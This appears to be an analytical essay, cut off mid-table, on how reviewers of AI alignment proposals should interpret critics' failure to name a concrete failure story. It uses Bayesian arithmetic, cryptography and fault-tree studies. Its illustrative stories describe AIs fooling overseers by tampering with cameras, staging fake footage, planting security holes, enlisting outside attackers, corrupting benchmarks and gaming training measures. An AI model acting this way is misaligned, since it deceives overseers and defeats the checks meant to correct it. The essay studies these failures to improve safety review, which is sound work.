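# Unimagined failures and the demand for concrete failure stories in reviews of AI alignment proposals

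## Failure stories and what a critic can offer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, even when the systems' plans are too complicated for their overseers to follow. Researchers propose ways to train or supervise a model that should keep it safe, and somebody has to decide how far to trust each proposal, often long before anyone can build the system it is for. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from the rest, which it calls "conceptual". A proposal on paper is mostly conceptual, so there is little to judge it by except how well it holds up when capable people criticize it.

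The builder puts the proposal forward and revises it. The critic tries to show that it fails. The reviewer listens to both and decides how much trust the proposal deserves. (One person can play all three parts, and some alignment researchers do.)

Builders of alignment proposals often ask critics to say exactly how a proposal would go wrong. They want a failure story, a concrete sequence of events, consistent with what people know about the world, in which the proposal leads to a bad outcome. The request is fair, because nobody can fix a flaw that nobody has located. But the actual failure may be one that no one can describe yet. The critic then has no failure story to offer, and the reviewer may become more confident in the proposal than the evidence justifies.

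### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before joining the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Filan, 2021), has given an unusually explicit account of how he uses failure stories in his research. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) starts from what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such an AI depends on what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with scale, and nobody knows these facts well enough. Christiano wants a method that works however these facts turn out, even in the worst case. He therefore looks for a training algorithm that is competitive with the unsafe alternatives and for which he can tell no plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

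He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might work and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. One story is enough to rule the algorithm out, even if he considers the events in it unlikely, because he is trying to establish that the algorithm is safe in every plausible world. Theoretical computer scientists judge an algorithm's worst-case running time in much the same way. If the algorithm runs slowly on one graph, its worst case is slow, however rarely such a graph turns up.

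A commenter under the essay wrote out the logic. The researcher wants to show that

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is a proposal, y is a plausible world and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. He picks some x and starts an empty list of counterexamples. He then looks for a y in which x is unsafe. If there is none, he has finished. If he finds one, he adds it to the list, looks for a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and goes round again. What makes this attractive is that no step has to deal with "there is" and "for all" at once. Researchers in programming languages use loops of this kind to generate programs automatically.

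Their formal loop stops when no counterexample exists, whereas the human critic in Christiano's can only report that she has not found one.

Christiano also likes the method for practical reasons. Thinking of one story about how an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice, so he can get through many ideas quickly. He can also do most of the thinking on simple or extreme toy cases. He estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of ending up with a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story.

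### The camera example

His first example is an AI trained with human feedback. It observes the world through cameras and acts by sending commands to motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of commands. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good each future looks, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgments. When running, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

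The failure story goes like this.

1. The predictive model captures reality better than the human evaluators do.
2. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that are plain to the model but invisible and incomprehensible to the humans.
3. That influence can extend to the cameras, so that they show a convincing fiction.
4. A fiction can look far better than any future that could really happen. The search therefore settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage one.

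The developers in this story asked for the plan that looks best on video, and the search found it, without anyone programming the AI to deceive. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and he doesn't claim to know when. He sees no contradiction between the story and anything he knows about the real world, and that is enough for him to give up on human feedback as a worst-case solution and keep looking.

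A later report keeps the structure and shrinks the setting. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the security system of a vault with a diamond in it. The owners pick plans by looking at predicted camera footage, and some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. (The report casts the work as a game between a builder and a "breaker", its word for the critic; Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has his own version of the game.)

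Christiano tests whether a story like this holds together by adding detail, since each new detail could contradict the rest of the story or something known about the world. For example, the AI might fool the humans by changing some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human would notice, and by sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It might benefit from corrupting the measurements if the developers asked it to design a new computing cluster and it can tamper with the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano can also specify the algorithm, including how the system searches for plans and what share of the budget goes to human evaluation.

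The camera story holds up under this scrutiny, but the first version of another of Christiano's stories did not. It described a failure of imitative generalization, a proposal to search only for models of the world that a human can understand and use to predict the same videos the AI predicts. In the story, the AI has learned to model the world as atoms and predicts the video directly from its simulation of them. To predict the video, a human then needs all the facts about atoms. Facts about how the atoms relate to anything people care about make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. Christiano found that this could not happen as told, because the computer is part of the world it models and cannot run a detailed low-level simulation of a world that includes itself.

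An AI that has to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way could still do so in terms that are lower-level than human ones, or alien to humans, and then the original difficulty comes back. So the extra detail ruled out one particular sequence of events, but not the process that had made it worrying.

### Stories, mechanisms and doubts

This is a good reason to distinguish a failure story from a mechanism claim, in which the critic names a process by which the proposal could fail without giving the full sequence of events. For example, a critic of human feedback might claim that the search selects for what evaluators can see, that the model also predicts things they cannot see, and that a hard enough search will find plans that look good to evaluators but are bad in ways they cannot see. This claim includes no details about cameras or emails, but the builder can use it to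 decide where to look for problems. The builder can also dispute it, for instance by arguing that the search will never be powerful enough to find such plans.

A critic may have only a bare doubt, which is the claim that something will probably go wrong, with neither a story nor a mechanism. For example, a critic might say that the system will be very capable, the world is complicated, and a scheme this simple is unlikely to work. Christiano describes something close to this in the comments as the trivial story, "Your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened." He treats his search as an attempt to find out whether the trivial story is plausible, by filling in how the model thinks and why that leads to disaster. On this view, a bare doubt is an unfinished story, though people dispute how much detail it needs to be plausible.

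The boundaries are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even the camera story has a gap at its second step, which says that there are plans humans could not comprehend. No human critic can write such a plan down, so Christiano's configuration files stand in for one, although humans can follow them. The camera story still counts as a story because it specifies the setting, what the system is searching for and how things end, so a builder can check each link.

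### What the demand is for

People may ask for a failure story for different purposes, and the request can be sensible for some purposes and doubtful for others.

People who ask for a failure story may want grounds to reject the proposal. Under a worst-case standard, a plausible story provides them. The usual objection is that this standard rejects proposals that would have worked, because the stories involve AI systems much simpler and stranger than any that training would produce. Christiano accepts that real networks will not look like his toy cases, but he doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning, and he says he has seen no alignment scheme that relies on complexity to work.

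They may also want directions for repair, which are hard to give without a specific story. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide that grew out of long conversations with Christiano, warns against discarding an algorithm because of a vague story. It recommends working on the sense that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" until one can state precisely why it breaks. Christiano's own sequence of proposals shows how specific stories guide repairs. The camera story depended on plans that evaluators could not assess, so the next proposal, iterated amplification, gave the evaluators AI assistants to point out consequences they would miss. In the failure story for amplification, an AI might arrive at its model of the world through a process too large to break into pieces for assistants to check, which would leave events outside the cameras' view as hidden as before. Imitative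 generalization was a response to that problem. A critic who had said only that human feedback seemed unsafe would have been right, but would have given Christiano no reason to try one of these ideas before another.

ARC later offered prizes on similar terms. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of getting a model to report what it has worked out about matters such as camera tampering. To qualify, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so breaking it would take a new one. Once ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle that too. The rules explicitly did not require a winner to solve the problem in the worst case. A prize meant that none of the known failure stories worked against the proposal, and ARC did not present it as a finding that the proposal was safe.

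The remaining purpose of asking for failure stories, and the disputed one, is to justify accepting a proposal. When critics have tried and failed to produce a story, the reviewer takes this as a reason to trust the proposal. Christiano and colleagues describe their ultimate goal as a strategy for which they can think of no counterexamples "despite trying hard", which can sound like the same reasoning. A commenter under the 2021 essay wrote that he had realized Christiano was after a solution for which "we can't think of" a plausible failure, and that this differs from a solution for which no plausible failure exists.

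Christiano replied that such distinctions do not matter until there is an algorithm for which nobody can think of a failure story, which he thought was a long way off. Researchers would then try to explain why it is impossible to come up with one, and a good explanation might amount to a strong argument for security. If they could not find an explanation, they would keep looking for both an explanation and a failure story, but by then applied work should be getting more of the effort. In the terms of this debate, he would want a positive argument from the builder that the proposal is safe, and would not settle for the absence of a known failure.

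This seems right as advice to a researcher. Someone who can still break every idea within a few days doesn't need to ask what it would mean to be unable to. But the distinction already matters to reviewers. A small panel with two weeks can run out of failure stories about a proposal that the whole field would break within the year, and its members still have to decide something when the two weeks are over.

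Christiano himself concludes little from the absence of a failure story. At best he expects convincing arguments for safety, short of proof, and some years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story. Experiments, he says, could still turn up failures nobody anticipated. If nobody finds a story, his next step is to implement the algorithm and see how it behaves. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether he would do anything more before letting such a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said that he would want a lot of work before any deployment in which a failure would be catastrophic: proofs of whatever properties can be proved, demonstrations of how the system could fail if key claims were wrong, and tests on deliberately hostile inputs. He would also change the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible while the safety arguments still apply,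 and test the results.

### Why critics fall silent

Sometimes critics have no failure story because nobody looked for the failure, even though someone could have imagined it. Christiano admits this happened in his own work. He came to think that iterated amplification probably cannot work when it has to break a question into a very large tree of smaller ones, and he says the problem "should have been obvious in advance". Too many other things might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved, and more critics with more time could have caught the problem.

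Alternatively, somebody may have seen the flaw and kept quiet. The critic may work for the builder, or may have raised earlier objections that had no effect. The demand for concreteness could make this worse. Christiano observes that stories about powerful AI start to feel a bit strange as one makes them more concrete, and telling a strange story to a sceptical audience takes some nerve. Extra time doesn't help a critic who needs a way to speak without suffering for it.

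An unimagined failure, strictly speaking, is one that no reviewer of the proposal can describe at the time, even with unlimited time and complete freedom to speak. One commenter illustrated the camera story with such a case. Some very dim goblins build an AI as clever as an average human and reward it for assembling furniture, judging its plans by video. Goblins lose track of objects once something has blocked their view for a couple of minutes. The AI finds that it can switch off its cameras, drag in finished pieces from the office next door and collect the reward, while the goblins conclude that it makes furniture by magic. A goblin critic could study the proposal for a year without thinking of that story, but he might still make the mechanism claim that the AI can keep track of things goblins cannot.

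## What follows when no one can name a failure

Suppose the goblin critic spends a year on the proposal and comes back with no failure story. The reviewer has learned something, since a year's work would have turned up many ordinary flaws. How much she has learned depends on how often he finds real flaws and how often he reports false ones.

She may have learned something, though some people would deny it. "The absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a popular motto, and textbooks list the argument from ignorance (nobody has shown that this is false, so it is true) as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that some versions of the argument are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works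 out when the motto is false. If someone looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none, a bear's visit becomes less likely, provided that tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. But the person has to look, because someone who stays in bed sees no tracks either way. They also have to use everything they know. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is not evidence either way. Similarly, a reviewer learns nothing from the silence of critics who are afraid to speak.

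Stephens points out that his argument doesn't settle how much the absence should count. For that the reviewer needs some numbers.

### How much silence is worth

She needs three probabilities. The prior p is how likely she thought a flaw was before the critics started. The detection rate d is the probability that critics produce a failure story if the proposal is flawed. The false alarm rate f is the probability that they produce a convincing failure story if the proposal is sound. Nobody seems to have measured these for alignment proposals, so the values below are only illustrations.

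Suppose half of 100 proposals are flawed, and critics find a convincing failure story for 80 percent of the flawed ones and for none of the sound ones. That leaves 60 proposals without a story, 10 of them flawed, so a reviewer looking at one of the 60 should put the probability of a flaw at about 17 percent. If the critics find stories for only 20 percent of the flawed proposals, 90 are left without one, 40 of them flawed, and the same lack of a story should lead the reviewer to a probability of about 44 percent.

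In general, flawed proposals get through in silence with probability 1 − d and sound ones with probability 1 − f. The probability of a flaw given silence is the flawed share of everything that gets through:

P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f). In the first example, p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and f = 0, so even odds become one to five. Silence lowers the odds of a flaw whenever d is larger than f, which is the same as Stephens's condition about the bear tracks.

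This means a critic with a bare doubt can't argue that the lack of failure stories makes a flaw more likely. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recalls the California politician Earl Warren, who testified before a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But if sabotage would have made a plot more likely, its absence has to make one less likely. The same goes for a critic who says that the lack of failure stories only shows how subtle the flaw must be. In the first example, the reviewer expects to hear a story 40 times in 100, which would make her certain of a flaw, and silence 60 times in 100, which would lower her probability to 17 percent. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two must average out to the 50 percent she started with.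 The critic may say that silence has lowered the probability very little, but he can't say that it has raised it unless he also thinks that a failure story would have lowered it.

The builder can't have it both ways either. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, study arguments in which someone rejects a claim because nobody has found a good reason for it. If the number of good arguments for a claim goes up with its probability of being true, and if more arguments are easier to find than fewer, then finding none counts against the claim. They think the most pressing objection is that the same reasoning works in the opposite direction, and that a person who counts the missing arguments on one side only has ignored half the evidence. They allow exceptions where there could be no independent arguments on the other side, but alignment isn't one of them, because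 builders can and do argue that their proposals are safe. So a reviewer who counts the missing failure stories should count a missing positive safety argument too. Suppose builders find a convincing safety argument for half of sound proposals and a tenth of flawed ones. A builder who has none has raised the odds of a flaw by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the reviewer's 17 percent becomes 26 percent. (This assumes that, given whether the proposal is sound, the builder's success doesn't depend on the critics'.)

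### Flaws that more searching cannot find

A single detection rate treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which becomes a problem when estimating what a longer search would achieve. Critics would eventually describe some flaws but would never imagine others. Suppose that 30 percent of flaws are unimaginable to them, which is a guess, since only the record of past failures could suggest a figure. If 50 of 100 proposals are flawed, even a perfect search for the remaining flaws finds only 35 of them. The other 15 are among the 65 proposals that nobody can break, so each of those 65 has about a 23 percent chance of being flawed. Giving these critics more time, or adding critics who think as they do, cannot lower that probability further, but critics with different ideas or an experiment might.

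A reviewer who doesn't know about the unimaginable flaws can greatly underestimate how many flaws remain after several rounds of review. Suppose each round finds half of the imaginable flaws that earlier rounds missed, and the first round catches 35 percent of all flaws. The reviewer knows this figure and assumes that each later round also catches 35 percent of the remaining flaws.

| Rounds without a failure story | Actual probability of a flaw | Probability the reviewer calculates |
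|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 5 | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 1% |

After one round of review, the reviewer's estimate is exactly right. After ten, she thinks the proposal is almost certainly sound, but almost one in four such proposals is flawed. She wrongly assumed that the remaining flaws were as easy to find as the ones already found.

### When critics may tell exotic stories

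Christiano's worst-case standard admits unlikely failure stories. In *My research methodology*, he says he included the one about an AI that models the world as atoms partly to show how far he will stretch "plausible". Under his standard, such a story is a valid objection to a proposal. For a reviewer who wants to know whether the proposal would fail in the actual world, it may be a false alarm, because some proposals ruled out by such stories would have worked.

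For her, then, the standard means a high f. If p stays at 0.5 and d at 0.8, raising f from 0 to 0.5 cuts the number of proposals that critics are silent about from 60 in 100 to 35. Ten of these are flawed in either case, so silence becomes less reassuring as the flawed share rises from 17 to 29 percent. If f reaches 0.8, critics are as likely to break a sound proposal as a flawed one, and their silence is no evidence of whether a proposal is sound.

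Passing a stricter review usually still counts for more, because allowing exotic stories should raise d as well. If d rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while f rises from 0 to 0.5, the probability that a proposal is flawed when no one can name a failure falls to 9 percent, because the stricter standard lets through a quarter as many flawed proposals but half as many sound ones. It is unknown whether real worst-case reviews are this selective, and the answer probably depends on how exotic the stories get.

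Christiano has ways of adjusting both rates, though he doesn't describe them that way. When a failure story seems to him to contradict something about the world that alignment might have to rely on, he may add that as an assumption and discard every story that violates it. This removes false alarms if the assumption is true, but if it is false, some of the discarded stories describe real failures, and d falls too. When he can't think of any failure story, he fills in more details of the algorithm, because a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. ARC asked entrants for its prizes to describe a proposal precisely enough that someone could see how to implement it. If a proposal is still only a paragraph long, a reviewer should give little weight to the fact that no one has found a failure story.

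### The case for overconfidence

The worry that the demand for failure stories makes reviewers too confident can now be more precise. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers accept a proposal when critics run out of failure stories.
2. Some flaws lead to failures that none of the critics can imagine.
3. Reviewers estimate the detection rate from the flaws they can imagine.
4. So reviewers trust the proposals that survive more than they should.

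Reviewers could accept a proposal just because no one has named a way it would fail, though neither Christiano nor ARC treats that as enough. Accepting proposals on that basis would not necessarily make reviewers overconfident. A reviewer who accepts every proposal that survives review, while correctly believing that a third of them are flawed, may be reckless, but she is not wrong about the odds.

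It is hard to deny that some flaws are unimaginable, and the argument holds if there are enough of them to matter. Cryptography is a similar case in which missed flaws have been counted. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST posted 69 proposed systems for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of them cryptanalysts had broken, meaning that the smallest proposed version was easier to break than a standard 128-bit cipher. They had broken 21 by the end of the first round of review, and by November 2023 they had broken 12 of the remaining 48. So the first round caught at most 21 of the 33 systems known to be broken by then, or 64 percent, and that percentage will fall if more of the systems are broken.

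Cryptanalysts did imagine the flaws behind these late breaks, given a few more years, so the count measures how much a thorough public search can miss in the time it has. Whether a flaw was unimaginable or just not yet imagined would have made no practical difference to someone choosing a system at the end of the first round, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to fund another round.

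The remaining claim is that reviewers estimate d from the flaws they can imagine. A reviewer could easily do this by giving her critics old proposals with known flaws and counting how many they catch, since every known flaw is one that somebody imagined. If the critics catch 80 percent of those, and 30 percent of all flaws are unimaginable, the true detection rate is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the reviewer uses 0.8, she gets 17 percent instead of the correct 31.

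Something like this happened in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. According to INFORMS (2011), a society for operations research, the sensors had a 0.90 probability of detecting a beacon 1,730 metres to the side, and on-site tests indicated that the equipment was working properly. Stone (2014), one of the analysts on the later search, says the ships covered the place where the wreck lay and thinks they would very likely have detected working beacons. The sensors may have been as good as the 0.90 suggested, but that figure applied only to a working beacon, and no test of the ships' equipment could have shown that the beacons were silent.

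After two years without success, the French investigators asked Stone and his colleagues to map where the wreck might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The analysts scattered 75,000 points over the area in proportion to the prior probability. For every failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by one minus the probability that the search would have found a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This applies the formula for silence to patches of ocean. Suppose a patch starts with 10 percent of the probability. After a failed search with a detection rate of 0.9, it drops to about 1 percent. If we also suppose a one in three chance that the beacons are dead, the detection rate falls to 0.6 and the patch keeps about 4 percent. The analysts gave the investigators one distribution that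 assumed working beacons and another that assumed dead ones. Stone later agreed that a joint distribution would have been better, because the failed search would then also have updated the probability that the beacons had failed. Searchers using the new maps found the wreck in April 2011, after a week.

When critics can't name a failure in an alignment proposal, their silence is evidence both that the proposal is sound and that they can't see this kind of flaw. If a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a flaw, she might also think the critics are equally likely to be good (with an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists) or poor (with a 20 percent chance). After they find nothing, she should lower her probability of a flaw to 33 percent and raise her probability that the critics are poor from 50 percent to 60 percent.

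The demand for failure stories doesn't produce overconfidence by itself. A reviewer can insist on a story, hear none, and still be as confident as she should be if she uses a detection rate of 0.56. She becomes overconfident if she uses too high a rate, which could happen in any kind of review. Ignoring false alarms also makes her overconfident. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.5, treating f as zero gives her a 17 percent chance of a flaw instead of the correct 29 percent. The demand would cause overconfidence if asking for stories led reviewers to overrate the search, which experiments on confidence would have to test.

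The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reviewers put too much weight on the absence of a known failure. Bernstein tests the hypothesis that systems unbroken after a round of public review have at least a 90 percent chance of being secure, with the rationale "Come on, how long does attack development take?" The known failure rate of such systems was 25 percent. But he made up the hypothesis as an example of what an optimist might expect, and he didn't survey any cryptographers. The argument therefore shows how a reviewer could go wrong and by how much, but not that the mistake is common.

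### Selection and patching

A reviewer who sees only proposals that survived earlier criticism is in a harder position. Suppose, again for illustration, that an immature field has 100 proposals. Ten are sound, 45 have a flaw that critics can name, and 45 have one that they can't. Critics find the nameable flaws, and the field drops those 45 proposals. None of the remaining 55 has a known flaw, but 45 of them would fail. The criticism was useful, since it reduced the share of flawed proposals from 90 percent to 82 percent.

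Bernstein notes that any process that skips publicly broken systems looks perfect at the moment of selection, and its mistakes show only as people develop new attacks. In January 2019 NIST picked 28 of the 48 unbroken systems for its second round. By Bernstein's count, cryptanalysts have since broken 10 of those 28, but only 2 of the 20 that NIST passed over. If the breaks were independent, a random choice would have done that badly less than one time in a hundred, but they weren't entirely independent, since four related systems were broken at once. One explanation he suggests is that NIST put more weight on speed than on security, and that faster systems tend to be less secure. When no candidate has a known flaw, people choose on other grounds, such as speed, and those grounds may favour the candidates with hidden flaws.

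Builders usually patch a broken proposal and bring it back, though, rather than drop it. Suppose they patch the 45 proposals with nameable flaws until critics can't name a failure in any of the 100. If every patch removed the flaw, 45 percent of the proposals are flawed, compared with 82 percent of those left if the 45 had simply been rejected. If every patch only turned a nameable flaw into an unnameable one, 90 percent are still flawed. The critics' silence would then be no evidence of soundness, because they would end up silent about every proposal, sound or not. Patching leaves a smaller share of flawed proposals than rejection only if at least 9 of the 45 patched proposals are now sound.

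A patch hides a flaw when it blocks the critic's story but leaves in place the process that produces the failure. For example, suppose a critic says that the AI could hold a photograph in front of the camera, and the builder adds a second camera. That story no longer works, but the AI is still searching for whatever looks best on video. The critic now has to explain how it would fool two cameras. After a few more rounds, he may be unable to describe a way to fool the system, while an AI that plans better than he does can still find one. This can happen without the builder intending it, because he keeps the changes that leave the critic without a story, including changes that make failures harder to describe.

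As Christiano's successive proposals improved, his failure stories became more exotic. This could mean that the remaining failures were becoming less likely, or that they were becoming harder for a critic to imagine. Large contests make this harder to judge. ARC received 197 proposals for its prizes and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. With that many entries and a published list of counterexamples, some proposals could avoid every counterexample on the list because they were unusual and nobody had yet had time to look for their flaws.

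Engineers who test safety-critical software have had the same problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers with no other information about it must see it handle 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If it fails, the developers fix the fault and the testers start again. Some people had proposed giving the repaired program the same test, as if it were new. Littlewood and Wright object that even a program nobody fixed would pass if the testers repeated the test often enough. Under their rule, a failure on the first demand means that the next version must handle 6,634 demands without a failure, and a failure on the 1,000th means 5,635. The new test is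 shorter than the original only if the failure came after many successful demands.

They also don't assume that the repair made the program more reliable, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to its unreliability, and the little data they had suggested that some faults contribute almost nothing. A repair can even introduce a worse fault, which their model doesn't allow for. Their figures don't transfer to alignment, since a critic's ideas are nothing like a random sample of the situations a system will meet, but the direction of the effect does. A proposal that has needed six patches should start its seventh review with a higher p than a similar proposal that has needed none, unless there is some reason to think that the patches fixed more than the six problems critics raised.

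Sometimes there is such a reason, because a builder can aim a patch at a whole class of failures, and it may remove flaws that nobody has named. ARC told entrants that many of its counterexamples would take a common form, in which "you get what you train for". If the builder trains a model to minimize some measure of error, the critic describes a model that picks whatever answer minimizes it, true or not. A good entry had to explain why training would not produce such a model, or work even if the model was actively strategizing about how to minimize the measure. A patch that met the second condition would prevent every failure that comes from gaming the measure, including those no critic could describe. Littlewood and Wright's reason for withholding credit would then be weaker, because the builder would know which process he had removed. Suppose that, in the example, such a patch fixes all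 45 nameable flaws and, once the other builders adopt it too, 15 of the unnameable ones. The share of flawed proposals falls to 30 percent, which is lower than story-by-story patching could ever bring it.

The reviewer still has to find out whether the patch covers the whole class of failures or only the examples. She could keep a few failure stories back until the builder has finished. If the patch also handles these, it has probably removed the process behind them, but it hasn't if each one needs its own patch. Bernstein mentions that people who tune a selection process on past data can take the same precaution by setting some of the data aside for evaluation. Somebody still had to imagine the stories she keeps back, so she has to rely on the builder's argument to judge how much further the patch reaches.

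## Whether asking for failure stories makes people overconfident

The argument that asking for failure stories makes people overconfident depends on reviewers judging a search for flaws by the flaws they can imagine. In the 1970s, psychologists began to study whether people do this, using the example of a car that won't start.

### Causes missing from the list

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a complicated system could fail. A fault tree begins with the failure and branches into types of cause, and each type branches into more specific causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, made one for a car failing to start and studied how its layout affects people's estimates. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the main results. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system,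 the engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start were due to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one that lacked three of the six named branches.

Problems on a missing branch belong under "all other problems", so students with a shorter tree should have put more there. Those who saw the full tree attributed 39 percent of the delays to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 8 percent to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 47 percent under "all other problems", but they put 14 percent there and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

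| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | Correct value for "all other problems" | Their estimate | Share of the missing probability they moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

This happened even though the instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The psychologists describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did noticeably better than the students on the measure in the last column, which is derived from the published figures, but only 29 mechanics took part (13 saw the full tree).

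Suppose someone fits a battery, a fuel system and an engine that never fail. This would prevent 86 percent of the delays according to the students who saw the shorter tree, but 53 percent according to those who saw the full tree. A reviewer is in much the same position once a builder has answered every failure story on her list. She will probably give too little weight to the catch-all hypothesis that something not on the list will go wrong. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, so a short list may lead her to underestimate the total risk too.

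The "correct" values come from other people's estimates, so the experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was nearer the truth. The students with the full tree might have overrated some causes just because they saw them named. The students also knew that cars have ignition systems, so a reminder would have helped, but nobody can remind a reviewer of an unimagined failure. It would be odd if people assigned more probability to causes they had never heard of than to causes they had forgotten, though the experiment didn't test this. A 1962 flood-plain study by Robert Kates, which Slovic and colleagues cite, is closer to the case of unimagined failures. Kates found that flood-plain managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about, and he blamed an inability to picture floods that had never occurred.

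In the students' defense, they could have assumed that whoever drew the diagram would have included the main causes, so anything missing had to be rare. A reviewer might reason the same way about a list from good critics. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. One is availability: people underestimate the unlisted problems because few of them come to mind. The other is ambiguity: people do think of a missing cause but assign it to a branch still on the diagram, as when someone counts a faulty alternator as a battery problem.

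The experimenters varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed people coming up with causes and sorting causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the designers of a fault tree couldn't eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the underestimate of the catch-all category, even though people had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree contains. If a reviewer thinks like the people in this experiment, trust in her critics doesn't explain why she gives the catch-all so little probability, even if that trust is justified.

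Ambiguous failure stories could easily mislead reviewers of alignment proposals. If the list contains "the AI tampers with the camera", a reviewer might take that to include an AI that bribes the technician who installs the cameras. When the builder adds a second camera, she may wrongly think he has dealt with both failures.

### How hard the failures are to think of

People in the fault-tree experiments were given a list of possible failures, but a critic has to think of them himself. How hard this feels to him may affect his confidence, separately from what he comes up with.

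*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) reviews the experiments behind this idea. People generally believe, correctly, that the more examples of something there are, the easier it is to think of some. They then reason in reverse and take difficulty as a sign that there are few examples. In an early experiment, people who had to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall 6. People who found failures hard to think of would likewise infer that there can't be many.

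Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), tested this with 227 psychology students who had a real exam. Some answered 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before it, and some just after learning their grades. At each time, one group listed nothing, and the others listed 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well or to do badly. A typical entry was "I may not study enough". Students asked for 12 listed about 10 on average and found the task much harder than those asked for 3 did. The students then rated their chances of success on 11-point scales.

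Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their chances at 8.2, and students who listed 3 ways to fail rated them at 6.9. A few minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their chances at only 7.0. Those who had to list 12 ways to fail rated them at 8.0, nearly as high as those who listed 3 ways to succeed.

A student who has written down ten ways to fail seems to have more reason to worry than one who has written down none. The difficulty of listing twelve ways was also no evidence about the exam, because the experimenters chose the number and the students who listed three would have found twelve just as hard.

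However, the experiment is stronger evidence that asking for a few failures lowers confidence than that asking for many raises it. Just before the exam, each group had only about 12 students, and the paper's planned comparisons don't include a direct test of 8.0 against 7.0. The reported test of 8.2 against 7.0 implies a standard error of about 0.56 for such differences. A gap of 1.0 is then about 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the drop from 8.2 to 6.9 passes it. Four weeks before the exam, listing 12 ways to fail neither raised nor lowered confidence.

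Two experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think they would have expected it, give stronger evidence that asking can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked each student to list either 2 or 10 ways the war might have turned out differently.

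In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who listed 2 ways put the losing side's chance of winning at 45 percent, while those who had to list 10 put it at 24 percent. A group who didn't know the result put either side's chance of winning at 55 percent.

The second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the result and listed nothing. The students now had to say what chance they would have given the actual winner if they had not known the result.

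| What the students did | Chance they gave the actual winner |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the result, listed nothing | 48% |
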